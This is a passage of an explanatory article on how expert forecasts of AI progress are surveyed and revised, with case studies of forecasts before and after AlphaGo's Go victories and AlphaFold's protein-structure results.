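# How quickly expert consensus catches up with sudden advances in AI

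## How expert opinion on AI is recorded, and how to measure its delay

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) progress are estimates of when machines will reach a stated level of ability, or of how likely they are to reach it by a stated year. Several research groups collect these estimates from specialists, and governments and companies use them in planning. More than once, AI systems have done something that most specialists had expected to be years away. Other advances that specialists expected soon did not arrive. Both kinds of error give experts a reason to change their forecasts, and how quickly and how far they do so matters to anyone who has to act before the next surprise.

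Expert consensus can be measured as the median or pooled answer that a defined group of experts gives to a stated question on a stated date. The experts need not agree much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the variation in its experts' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A single consensus date therefore summarises a very wide range of opinion, and it depends a good deal on whom the organisers ask, what they pay for and how they combine the answers.

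### Surveys, tournaments, panels and platforms

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each round puts nearly the same questions to a new list of people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which went to about 20,000 researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those whose addresses worked, 15% (2,778 people) replied. The 2016, 2022 and 2024 rounds drew 352, 738 and 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

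Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey could claim $50 whatever they answered, which was meant to raise the response rate. The *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the payment, repeated reminders and a deliberately vague invitation as ways to stop people with strong views about AI risk from dominating the sample. The payment gave respondents no reason to think harder about the dates they forecast, and the questionnaire took about 15 minutes.

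Half the respondents give the number of years until they think a milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having been reached. The other half give the probability that it will be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. To pool the answers, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the median expert's 50% date. Suppose three experts give a milestone a 60%, a 55% and a 5% chance of arriving by 2050. The median expert's 50% date falls before 2050, but the three probabilities average only 40%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% after 2050. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

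A forecasting tournament has a closed list of entrants, a fixed set of questions and prizes for good forecasts. Tournaments also identify "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. Most of them earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for a year in a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI and other dangers and spent months debating them. The organisers took the median of each group separately. A combined median would have hidden the groups' disagreement about AI risk, which was still substantial at the end.

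Rewards for accuracy need a scoring rule under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A common one is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Someone who believes 30% and reports 30% expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting either 50% or 10% would raise the expected penalty to 0.25. However, nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until 2040.

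The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, ties pay to accuracy in this way and asks its members new questions every month. It began with 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Murphy and colleagues report medians, reweighted so that groups with low response rates still count in proportion. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. For some distant questions, the organisers avoid the scoring problem by asking what the panel itself will conclude, for example whether most members will one day agree that a certain level of AI exists. This gives the question a clear answer but makes it partly a forecast of colleagues' opinions.

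A panel can show whether the same people have changed their minds. LEAP first repeated a question in April and May 2026, nine months after its first wave, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. When two surveys have different respondents, part of any shift may only reflect who replied. ESPAI, for instance, went from two publication venues to six in 2023, so Grace and colleagues checked whether researchers from the original two held different views from the rest, and found that their views were much the same. But a panel may become less representative over time, because its members see how their forecasts compare with everyone else's and after a year may know more about forecasting AI than others in their profession.

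Open platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone forecast on any day, for points or for gains in a market, and they combine the forecasts continuously. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit these platforms with reacting faster than annual surveys and with a good record on well-specified, short-term questions. They also warn that participants select themselves and that markets work badly when a bet ties up money for decades. The AI Futures Project runs a simpler open exercise, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a yearly questionnaire that anyone can answer, skipping any question they like. Its organisers take the median of all participants' medians. Because none of these crowds is a defined group of experts, their forecasts are more useful as a faster-moving comparison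 for expert surveys than as a record of expert opinion.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

Much of the argument about dates concerns two ESPAI questions. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about full automation of labour (FAOL), which exists when, for every occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents should ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider feasibility, not adoption.

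In 2023 the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Earlier rounds also showed a gap of more than sixty years, even though the two sound nearly the same. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. One possibility they raise is that FAOL seemed further off because respondents in that group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The form of the question also affects the answers. For HLMI, people who named years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

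Other researchers define HLMI differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. The AI Futures Project counts only cognitive tasks and excludes physical work such as plumbing. Even specialists confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to the 2023 ESPAI result, though the respondents were given the stricter definition. A reader comparing dates from different surveys could easily mistake a difference in definitions for a revision of ten or twenty years that no expert made. Any measure of delay has to compare answers to the same question in the same form.

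### Four quantities that people confuse

The complaint that "the experts were years behind" can mean at least four different things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. In the example, the milestone is a machine that can tune any piano without help, and a panel of experts predicts several times what year it will arrive.

| Date | What happens | Panel's median year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | First survey | 2032 |
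| 1 March 2024 | A laboratory demonstrates the machine in public | |
| April 2024 | Second survey | 2031 |
| October 2024 | Third survey | 2027 |
| January 2025 | The organisers publish the April 2024 answers | |
| October 2025 | Fourth survey | 2024 (already done) |

Milestone error is the forecast year minus the year the milestone was reached, so a forecast of 2032 for a milestone reached in 2024 has an error of +8 years. A positive number means the forecast was too late. The error describes beliefs from before the event, so nothing the panel does afterwards can change it. A single error is weak evidence against the experts, because the median is the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of happening, and well-calibrated experts should see about half of all milestones arrive before it. A list of famous surprises is even weaker evidence, because it leaves out the milestones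 that came late or have not happened yet. The date of the event can also be hard to determine. ESPAI counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year of choosing to, which may be true well before any public demonstration.

Response lag is the time from the public result until the panel's answer to the same question has made more than half of its eventual change. In this case the answer eventually moved eight years, from 2032 to 2024. It had moved one year by April 2024 and five by October, so it passed the halfway mark between one and seven months after the demonstration. The record can't narrow that range. If the organisers had skipped the two 2024 surveys, the measured lag would have been "up to nineteen months", even though the experts' views had changed at the same pace. Infrequent surveys make experts look slow, or at least can't show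 that they were quick.

Publication lag is the time between collecting the answers and publishing them, nine months for the April survey. A reader in January 2025 learns that experts expect the piano tuner in 2031, although the experts had abandoned that date by October 2024. The organisers cause this delay, and in real surveys it can be long. Grace and colleagues collected their answers in October 2023 and quickly released a preprint, in January 2024, but the journal version did not appear until October 2025. By then AI Impacts had still not published its 2024 round, and early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues were citing the 2023 figures as the most recent large survey. Shorter intervals reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presented LEAP's fourth wave, new results on a hard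 programming benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) already suggested that the median forecast was too low.

The last quantity is a mistake about the present. In April 2024 the panel predicted that the piano tuner was seven years away, when it had already existed for at least a month. Some members had presumably not heard about it. Others may have seen the demonstration and decided that it fell short of "any piano". The design of a survey can add to the mistake. ESPAI kept all its old tasks on the list, regardless of whether AI seemed to have managed them already, and asked how many years remained. A gamma curve puts all its probability after the day of the survey, so the pooled date for a finished task can be close to the present but never in the past. A forecast of "two years from now" for something that exists may reflect ignorance, a strict reading of the wording or a form with no good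 place to write "done", and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

### How honest forecasts should move

All of this needs an event to start the clock. For events that have not happened yet, slowness has to show up in the pattern of revisions, and probability theory gives a standard to hold them against. Suppose an expert gives some event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2035 and also expects, on average, to be at 30% a year from now. Then she already has her reasons for the higher number and ought to adopt it today. In symbols, with p(t) as the probability at time t of a fixed event by a fixed date:

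E[p(t+1) | what is known at t] = p(t)

The expected value of an expert's probability tomorrow equals her probability today. Suppose she gives an event a 20% chance of happening by a deadline, which means it happens in 8 of 40 equally likely futures. A benchmark result due next month is good in 10 of those futures, and the event happens in 5 of the 10, so a good result should move her to 50%. The result is poor in the other 30, and the event happens in 3 of them, so a poor result should move her to 10%. Her average probability after the result is (10 × 50% + 30 × 10%) / 40, which is still 20%. She knows she will revise her probability, but she can't know in advance whether the revisions will raise or lower it on average.

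Predictable drift means that revisions have a foreseeable average direction, which is a sign that the earlier ones were too small. If forecasters regularly raise their probabilities after a breakthrough and then raise them again the next quarter without fresh news, an outsider could have forecast more accurately by making the whole change at once.

Counting upward and downward revisions does not test for this, because frequent small revisions in one direction can balance rare large ones in the other. In the example above, a fall was three times as likely as a rise, and the imbalance grows as the event becomes less likely. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. After one year without it, nine remain and the chance is 16.6%. The forecaster therefore has a 98% chance of cutting her forecast by 1.7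 points and a 2% chance of raising it by 81.7 points to certainty, so the expected change is zero. The most likely history by far is ten small cuts in a row, which would not be proof of stubborn optimism. For a very likely event, one should expect a long string of small rises instead.

If forecasts don't drift, their revisions should average close to zero, with the rare big jumps included. Checking this takes many questions, which is a problem for AI because a single piece of news can move most of the forecasts together. Fifty forecasts about language models, taken before and after the same breakthrough, are closer to one test than to fifty. A convincing case for drift needs several separate periods in which forecasters kept making the same sort of revision.

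The rule also applies only to the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date. Most headlines report a median arrival date, which can move predictably even when the expert has made no error. Suppose an expert in 2025 thinks that a milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year, if it has not arrived already, and a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The yearly chance is then about 3.4%, since 0.966 to the power of 20 is about one half, and her median date is 2045. If a year passes without the milestone and she learns nothing else, the yearly chance is still 3.4%, so her median date becomes 2046. It will keep moving one year later for every year without the milestone. Her probability of arrival by 2045 has meanwhile dropped from 50% to 48.2%, which balances the 3.4% chance that the milestone would have arrived during the year and raised that probability to 100%.

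When an expert's median date stays the same from one survey to the next, her expected wait has become shorter. If she names 2045 in 2025 and again in 2035, she has cut the expected wait from 20 years to 10 and roughly doubled the yearly chance, to 6.7%. In the ESPAI surveys, the pooled date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but the wait fell from about 45 years to about 38.

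How far an expert's median date should move back after an uneventful year depends on how likely the expert thinks arrival is in each future year. An expert who thinks arrival is equally likely at any moment between the start of 2025 and the start of 2065 has a median of 2045, and a year without arrival or other news moves that median back by only six months. An expert who is sure of the exact year doesn't move the date. Since median dates tend to stay the same or move later when there is no news, a series of surveys in which they move earlier is stronger evidence that experts have changed their minds than the dates alone suggest.

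By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who consistently gives human-level AI the same chance of arriving each year will always predict the same wait, so the familiar joke that it is always twenty years away doesn't necessarily describe a bias. Sarma and colleagues list this "moving horizon" among the biases of expert surveys, citing a small set of historical predictions that put general AI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever people made them. If those predictions are biased, it is because the forecasters should probably have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance after decades without the event, which would have moved the predicted date back by more than a year for each year that passed.

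## Go: forecasts before and after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) described the win as a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted". Testing that claim requires a date for the achievement and forecasts made before it, and establishing either is not entirely straightforward.

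AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion, in private between 5 and 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games, although Fan won two of five informal games with less time per move. The public learned of the match on 27 January 2016, when DeepMind published a paper in the journal *Nature* and Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo*. Outside forecasters couldn't react for almost four months, so a fair measure of their response lag starts at the announcement. AlphaGo then beat Lee, who ranked fourth in the world, 4–1 in a match from 9 to 15 March. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, who ranked first.

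### Why Go looked hard

A chess program lists its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and then scores the resulting positions, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why this method fails in Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves at each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250, and a game of Go lasts much longer. Scoring is the bigger problem, because the worth of a Go stone depends on all the other stones on the board.

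From about 2005, programmers avoided the scoring problem by using Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays a position out to the end many times with random moves, counts the wins, and spends more time on the moves that win more often. By 2014, this method had brought the best programs to the level of a very strong amateur.

AlphaGo kept the search and added two neural networks to guide it. DeepMind trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves from human games until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, then improved it by having the program play against itself. This network narrows the search to a few plausible moves. A "value network" estimates from the position alone who is likely to win, so the program does not have to rely only on playing random moves to the end of the game.

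### Forecasts made before January 2016

Two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the *New York Times* suggested that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go, a line quoted in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*. In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, expected a machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He was right about the date, but he wrongly thought that Monte Carlo techniques would play no significant part.

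The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time. In 2014 a reporter for *Wired* asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought even that might be too optimistic (extract in *The Mystery of Go*, 2014). Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs had been improving by about one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had a Go program of their own, expected success "eventually" and gave no date.

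A show of hands in June 2012 looks worse for the experts, but it was a poor survey. At a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, with some 33 Turing Award winners on the programme, the computer chess pioneer Ken Thompson told the audience how over-optimistic his colleagues had once been about chess. Right afterwards, a moderator asked how long computers would take to master Go, starting at about ninety years and working down in tens. A fair number of people chose ten years, and only one chose less, to laughter from the rest. Some people seem to have taken "fifty years" to mean "within fifty years" and others "about fifty years from now", and many never raised a hand.

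Others expected programs to beat the best human Go players much sooner. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in programs' playing strength and projected that they would pass the best humans in four years. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Implied year | Error against March 2016 |
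|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | within ten years | by 2017 | none |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | four years | 2015 | −1 year |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | "maybe ten years" | 2024 | +8 years |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | about a decade at the current rate | 2024 | +8 years |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | five years at most | by 2020 | none |

Strictly, Coulom's error is closer to nine years, because AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was already the event he was asked to forecast. If the achievement Bostrom forecast is dated to 2017 instead, his error falls to seven years.

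Go enthusiasts also predicted progress too early. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a poll on a players' forum, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold a 7 dan rank on the KGS Go server within two years. No program reached that rank, even briefly, until almost four years after the poll.

### Were the experts a decade out?

The forecast closest to a full decade comes from Japan. In March 2015, computers beat the veteran professional Cho Chikun when they started with four extra stones on the board, but lost when they started with three. According to *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (2016), an article for the Information Processing Society of Japan, the general view was that an even win over a professional was still about ten years off. AlphaGo won an even game against a professional seven months after the Cho match. The article doesn't specify who held this view or how anyone had established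 it.

Brundage (2016) makes much the same complaint in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which appeared the day before the Lee match. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about Go and thought that the "ten years" was based on a few cherry-picked remarks. He had a contrary remark from Bowling, and had heard that game-AI specialists at a gathering about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

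Brundage also points to DeepMind's greater spending. He says DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and Facebook's ran on at most 64 graphics processors.

DeepMind's tests show how much this mattered. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 800 means winning 99 in 100. The smallest version of AlphaGo scored about 2,200 and the largest well over 3,000. Brundage estimates that the smallest version was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than the newest. He concludes that the result may have been a few years ahead of the trend, and that forecasters should have allowed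 for somebody spending far more on the problem.

The trend was less helpful than Yamashita's success suggests. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap. If a dan is worth roughly one stone and programs gained one a year, an even game was about four years away, in 2017. Coulom's forecast of ten years therefore implied that progress would slow down, and he had grounds for thinking so. Araki's doctoral thesis on computer Go, *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ* (2017), reports that programs hardly improved from about 2012 until 2015. In March 2015 they still needed four stones. Extending the trend from the previous two years would have given no date for an even game. Yamashita came within a year of the right answer because a sudden jump made up for the plateau, and his trend line had predicted neither.

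The hardware doesn't excuse the forecasts either, because predicting when a machine will win includes predicting how much money people will spend on it. Hardware was also only part of the reason AlphaGo was so strong. Even with its search switched off, it played better than all earlier programs, which Brundage himself considers one of the most interesting findings.

Public signs of this appeared in December 2014, ten months before Fan Hui lost, when two groups showed that neural networks could learn to predict experts' moves. One group, which included DeepMind researchers, concluded that combining networks with tree search should lead to "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible" (quoted in *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*). American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) relayed a report in *MIT Technology Review* that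 human mastery of Go was "about to fall". In the forum discussion *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (June 2015), one participant still guessed 2030, but allowed that a breakthrough could bring the date forward.

Some specialists were surprised. "We did not expect this to happen so soon," Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, on the day after the announcement. But the only numerical forecast from just before the announcement is much less pessimistic than the quotations. Metaculus had asked whether a program would beat a professional in 2016, and Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the crowd put the chance at 30%. A constant 30% chance each year would give a 51% chance over two years. However, Facebook's work on Go was already public by then, and Metaculus users were not a panel of Go experts. On this evidence, some well-informed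 people were off by eight or nine years and others were about right, but nobody knows what the median expert expected.

### Between the two matches

When the news came out, the Metaculus forecast rose from 30% to 90%. It did not go higher because users were unsure whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count.

The harder question was whether AlphaGo could beat Lee. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February, six days after the announcement, and eventually drew 571 forecasters. Their average soon settled at about a 65% chance of an AlphaGo win and stayed there until the eve of the match. The Metaculus average was 64%. Neither site had collected forecasts on the question before the announcement, so we don't know how much opinion changed, but most of the change must have happened within days. Some superforecasters may have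 been more doubtful. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recalled them giving AlphaGo about a 20% chance. The two sites' averages don't show whether he was right, because anyone could contribute a forecast.

AI researchers also reacted at once, but their forecasts were vaguer. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Conn he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer, although Lee was considerably stronger than Fan. Bart Selman of Cornell University thought it "quite likely" that superhuman play was within reach.

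Go players were slower to catch up. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a forum poll, only 23 of 113 voters picked AlphaGo. Lee was confident of winning, and Hyung Gu Lynn, writing when AlphaGo led 2–0, recalled that top professionals had expected an overwhelming human victory. They could correctly judge from the October games that the program had been weaker than Lee then, but they couldn't tell how much it had improved since. One forum member, Uberdude, had expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1 and said his main uncertainty was how much AlphaGo had improved.

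Brundage tried to estimate part of the improvement. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo at two seconds a move, and he extrapolated the relationship between computing power and Elo rating to the roughly five minutes a move it would have against Lee. The result was a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's, without counting any improvement in the program. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance".

After two games, opinion had swung sharply toward AlphaGo. On Metaculus, 73 forecasters answering *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* put the chance at 25%, or about 9% per game if the games were independent. Lee won the fourth game. The forecasters may have overreacted to the first two games, though one result is weak evidence of that.

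### Did Go change expectations of general AI?

Nielsen (2016), in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, asked whether AlphaGo would prove more widely useful than Deep Blue, which had been useful for little besides chess. Brundage thought AlphaGo's methods were fairly general, but pointed out that researchers were still using them to build narrow systems. An expert who agreed could revise a forecast about Go by eight years without changing a forecast about human-level AI.

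One survey took place before the match and another after it. For the first, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-like ability, strongly influenced that figure. They supplied 72 of the replies, and their median was 2040. The median was 2050 for the most-cited AI researchers and 2048 or 2050 for the other groups.

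The first ESPAI survey began on 3 May 2016, seven weeks after Lee's last game (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Respondents who were asked to name a year, as in the earlier polls, gave a median of 2057 for a 50% chance, which was later than in those polls. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) calls this surprising given recent progress, but less so because the definition had changed.

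The 2016 survey asked about a much harder milestone than the earlier polls, which should make its forecast later by an unknown number of years. Its respondents were all published machine-learning researchers. The most similar group in the earlier polls is the most-cited researchers, but only 29 of them replied, and they were older than the average academic. Differences between respondents can be larger than any plausible effect of AlphaGo. In 2016, the pooled forecast was 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The two surveys might therefore look as they do even if experts brought their dates forward by ten years after the match.

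The 2016 respondents thought their field was speeding up. Two-thirds said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, although the median career was only six years long. But they did not expect a program to learn Go as efficiently as a person any time soon. When asked how long it would take for a program to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, they gave a pooled answer of 17.6 years. For comparison, the questionnaire gave figures of probably about 50,000 games for Lee over his life and perhaps a hundred million for AlphaGo against itself. Researchers who expected this to take so long had little reason to treat AlphaGo as strong evidence about machines that could do every human job.

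## Protein structure prediction: forecasts before and after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape in the laboratory, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take years. When the chemist Christian Anfinsen accepted a Nobel Prize in 1972, he proposed that the sequence fully determines the shape, and researchers spent most of the next fifty years trying to compute the shape from the sequence.

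DeepMind's AlphaFold won the field's main contest in 2018. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, produced many predictions about as accurate as experimental structures. Protein researchers, unlike Go programmers, had scored their methods on the same scale for two decades, so the surprise is easier to measure.

### A blind test every two years

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did not work in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, write that some of the successes may have been "postdictions" of structures the predictors already knew. In 1994 the computational biologist John Moult and others therefore set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that have just determined a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence but withhold the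 structure. Entrants usually have three weeks to submit their models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, knowing the entrants only by number.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and measure how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its experimental position. They calculate the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an atom is an ångström or two wide) and average the four percentages. A prediction with 50%, 75%, 90% and 97% would score 78. A random prediction scores roughly 20, a score of 50 means that the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Moult regards about 90 as competitive with experiments, which have errors of their own.

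At CASP, other people choose the test cases and the answers are not public. This makes a breakthrough there easier to believe than one a laboratory announces on its own test, where it has to convince critics that it didn't choose easy cases or train its program on the answers. Critics can also check the remaining doubts quickly. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who worked on structure prediction, wondered whether the 2020 proteins had been unusually easy. The organisers had already measured their difficulty and found them harder than those of the previous few rounds.

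In the summer of 2020 the assessors also suspected cheating. At an online meeting in August one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the anonymous group 427 was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory entered a target protein whose structure it had failed to work out from X-ray data for almost a decade, so nobody could have copied the answer. Group 427, which turned out to be DeepMind, sent models good enough to solve the structure. The other groups' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors.

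The timetable also slows the exchange of methods. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, an essay on the 2018 round, AlQuraishi (2018) complains that research groups guard their methods until the results come out, so they learn from one another only once every two years.

### The scores

In the early rounds of CASP, the only reliable method was to copy the structure of a related protein. Proteins with no detectable relative of known structure, called "free modelling" targets, were the hardest. In 1997 the *New York Times* headlined its report "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016.

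The field recovered by making better use of evolutionary data. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other. Comparing versions of the same protein from many species can therefore show which parts of the chain are close together when it folds. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) – Round XIII* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports that for many years only a little over 20% of the most confidently predicted contacts were right. The figure rose to 47% in 2016 and, with neural networks, to 70% in 2018.

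The first AlphaFold predicted the probabilities of different distances between each pair of amino acids, then adjusted the shape of the chain to fit them as closely as possible. AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to turn the related sequences into three-dimensional coordinates, and DeepMind trained that network as a whole to get the final structure right. As it runs, the network repeatedly revises its estimate of the distances and its choice of which related sequences to use.

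| CASP round | Best models on the hardest targets (GDT_TS) | AlphaFold's own results |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 40 | did not take part |
| 2018 | over 60 | best model for about a third of targets |
| 2020 | about 85 | median of 92.4 overall, 87.0 on the hardest targets |

The values in the middle column come from trend lines through the best model any group submitted for each target. The medians come from DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). In 2020 about two-thirds of targets had a model above 90. Another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of them, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) – Round XIV* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

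### What specialists expected after 2018

AlQuraishi wrote his first essay just after the 2018 conference. He estimated that AlphaFold had advanced the field about 1.8 times as much as the average recent round, or "two CASPs in one". He wrote that if this faster trend continued, the mean score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds, by 2022, and the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape could then count as solved.

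He put little trust in this projection because he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and new protein structures were not appearing any faster than before. He attributed the double step to advances by two academic groups. One had learned to predict distances and the other had a better way of folding the chain, and AlphaFold had achieved the effect of combining the two before anyone else could. The arrival of DeepMind's engineers in the field was a one-time event, so he suspected that some people had left the conference too optimistic.

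Others were cautious too. Foldit's *AlphaFold*, a post from the makers of an online protein-folding game, called the 2018 result incredible but said the problem was "still far from" solved. In July 2019, KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* repeated the estimate that the problem would take about four more years, even at AlphaFold's pace. The CASP organisers wrote in October 2019 that methods could now essentially predict the basic fold of a single protein, given a few dozen related sequences, but were still "a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures". They expected further progress in 2020 but didn't say how much.

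No survey or prediction market seems to have recorded a numerical forecast of the 2020 scores. The closest is a guess AlQuraishi made shortly before the announcement, which he describes in his second essay, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). When he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he assumed a median score of about 80, which would already have been two years earlier than he had expected. A few days later he learned that the median was 92.4.

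The size of his error depends on the milestone. AlphaFold 2 reached the level he had projected for 2022 two years early (comparing his mean with DeepMind's median). He also recalls not expecting scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, which would be an error of seven to nine years. But he wrote that date down only after the result, and people's memories of their past expectations are not very reliable.

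Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Some specialists may well have thought it was decades away before 2016, when scores had hardly moved for more than ten years, but none of these written forecasts was wrong by decades. As with Go, the error looks larger in later descriptions than in the forecasts themselves.

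AlQuraishi's forecast was also fairly accurate for every group except DeepMind. In 2018 he expected the typical error to shrink to about 4 ångströms by 2022, and he thought the second-best group's results in 2020 were roughly on track for that. AlphaFold 2's typical error that year was already 1.6 ångströms.

### How much of a warning was the 2018 result?

A forecast that 2020 would bring the same gain as 2018 would have been more accurate than the specialists' forecasts. The best scores on the hardest targets had risen by at least 20 points in the 2018 round, and another 20 would have taken them to 80 or more.

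This is easy to say in hindsight, and the same rule fails on another CASP measure. The precision of contact predictions rose by more than 20 points in both 2016 and 2018, so the rule would have put it above 90% in 2020. But precision didn't improve that year, perhaps because researchers had moved on to predicting distances. A single large jump doesn't show how large the next one will be, and AlQuraishi had sensible reasons to think this one was exceptional.

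Still, AlQuraishi and the organisers seem to have adjusted too little. They treated AlphaFold mainly as raising the field's starting point, and expected progress to continue at roughly its usual speed. They could also have asked what a well-funded team that had beaten everyone at its first attempt might do with two more years. AlQuraishi had even built an early version of what became a main part of the answer, a network that learned the whole path from sequence to structure. It did badly in the 2018 round, which can't have encouraged him to expect much from the approach by 2020.

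Specialists made better use of the 2018 result in their own research. By 2020 other groups had clearly overtaken the first AlphaFold, and public online programs had roughly caught up with it. They did this even though DeepMind had not published the full details until months after the conference and had not released the code at that time.

### Accurate, but solved?

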